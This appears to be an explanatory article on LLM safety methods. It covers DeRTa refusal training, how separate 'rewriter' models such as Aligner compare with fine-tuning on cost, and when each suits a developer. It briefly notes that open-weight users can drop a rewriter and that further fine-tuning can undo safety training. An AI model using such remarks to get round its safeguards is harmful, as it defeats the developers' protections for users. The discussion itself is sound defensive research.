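In the first term, the model sees a harmful opening of random length and learns to continue with the safe answer. The second term teaches the model to break off with "sorry" at any position t in the harmful answer, so a 200-token answer gives it 200 chances to learn to stop. Neither term uses the harmful tokens as targets, so the model doesn't learn to write them.

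DeRTa needed only 3,000 harmful requests, alongside 60,000 ordinary training examples. Averaged over six types of attack, the share of harmful responses was 8.7% for a large Mistral model, compared with 79.1% after ordinary safety training, and 8.8% for Llama 3 70B, compared with 70.6%. Helpfulness scores changed by half a point or less. For the official chat version of Llama 3 70B, harmful responses fell from 34.9% to 2.2%, while average helpfulness fell from 89.3 to 87.0. The helpfulness tests covered mathematics, knowledge and general instructions, so they are weak evidence about whether the model refuses sensitive but harmless questions. DeRTa teaches the model to apologise and stop, not to offer a better answer, and a user who watches the answer appear will already have read the harmful opening.

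### When is a separate rewriter worth having?

The case for a separate rewriter is clearest when the original model is closed. A developer who uses GPT-4 or Claude through an API usually can't train it with DeRTa or OpenAI's reward, but can pass its answers through a rewriter. Ji and colleagues improved answers from three closed models this way.

One rewriter can also serve many upstream models; Aligner worked with 11 after a single training run. The resources saved in training depend heavily on the upstream model's size. For a 70-billion-parameter model, DPO takes roughly 11 times the resources of training Aligner. For a 7-billion-parameter model, DPO takes only 1.125 times the resources of training an Aligner of the same size, so a developer with one small open model saves almost nothing by training a rewriter instead.

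Even when the original model is large, using a separate rewriter instead of fine-tuning saves computation only at first. Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on 50,000 examples of 500 tokens, three times over, means training on 75 million tokens. Training on a token takes about three times the computation of generating one, so the fine-tuning takes as much computation as running a 7-billion-parameter rewriter on about 2.25 billion tokens. A rewriter that reads a 400-token draft and writes a 400-token answer would reach that total after roughly 2.8 million answers, which a busy chatbot would soon pass. The rewriter would also make users wait longer for every answer.

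A better argument for a rewriter is that safety rules change. OpenAI, for example, moved from refusing anything close to advice on wrongdoing to asking whether an answer would materially help someone cause harm. Putting a new rule into a large model means training it again and checking that nothing else has got worse. A small rewriter takes much less time to retrain, and a prompted one needs only new instructions. But the Aligner experiments don't measure how well a rewriter adapts to a new rule, and Ji and colleagues treat correctors that follow precise instructions as future work.

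A rewriter also keeps working when the upstream model changes. In experiments by Maini and colleagues, a conventionally trained model complied with almost no harmful requests after safety training, but much of its harmful compliance returned after further training on mathematics problems. A company that lets customers fine-tune its model could keep using the same rewriter afterwards. This works only while the company runs the system, because anyone who downloads the weights can leave the rewriter out. A model released openly therefore needs its safety training built in.

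However, the rewriter is a second model that can fail, either by missing a dangerous answer or by spoiling a good one, as the IBM tests of Aligner suggest. Retraining can spoil good answers too, as the RLHF and DPO results show, but the developer can find out before release and try another method. A new version of the upstream model may produce drafts unlike any the rewriter has seen, so developers need to test the two models together at each upgrade.

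A developer who controls the upstream model could also combine the two approaches by placing a rewriter between the model and its users as soon as a problem appears, then using the rewriter's good corrections for supervised fine-tuning. If the retrained model does as well on new prompts without the rewriter as with it, the developer can switch the rewriter off.
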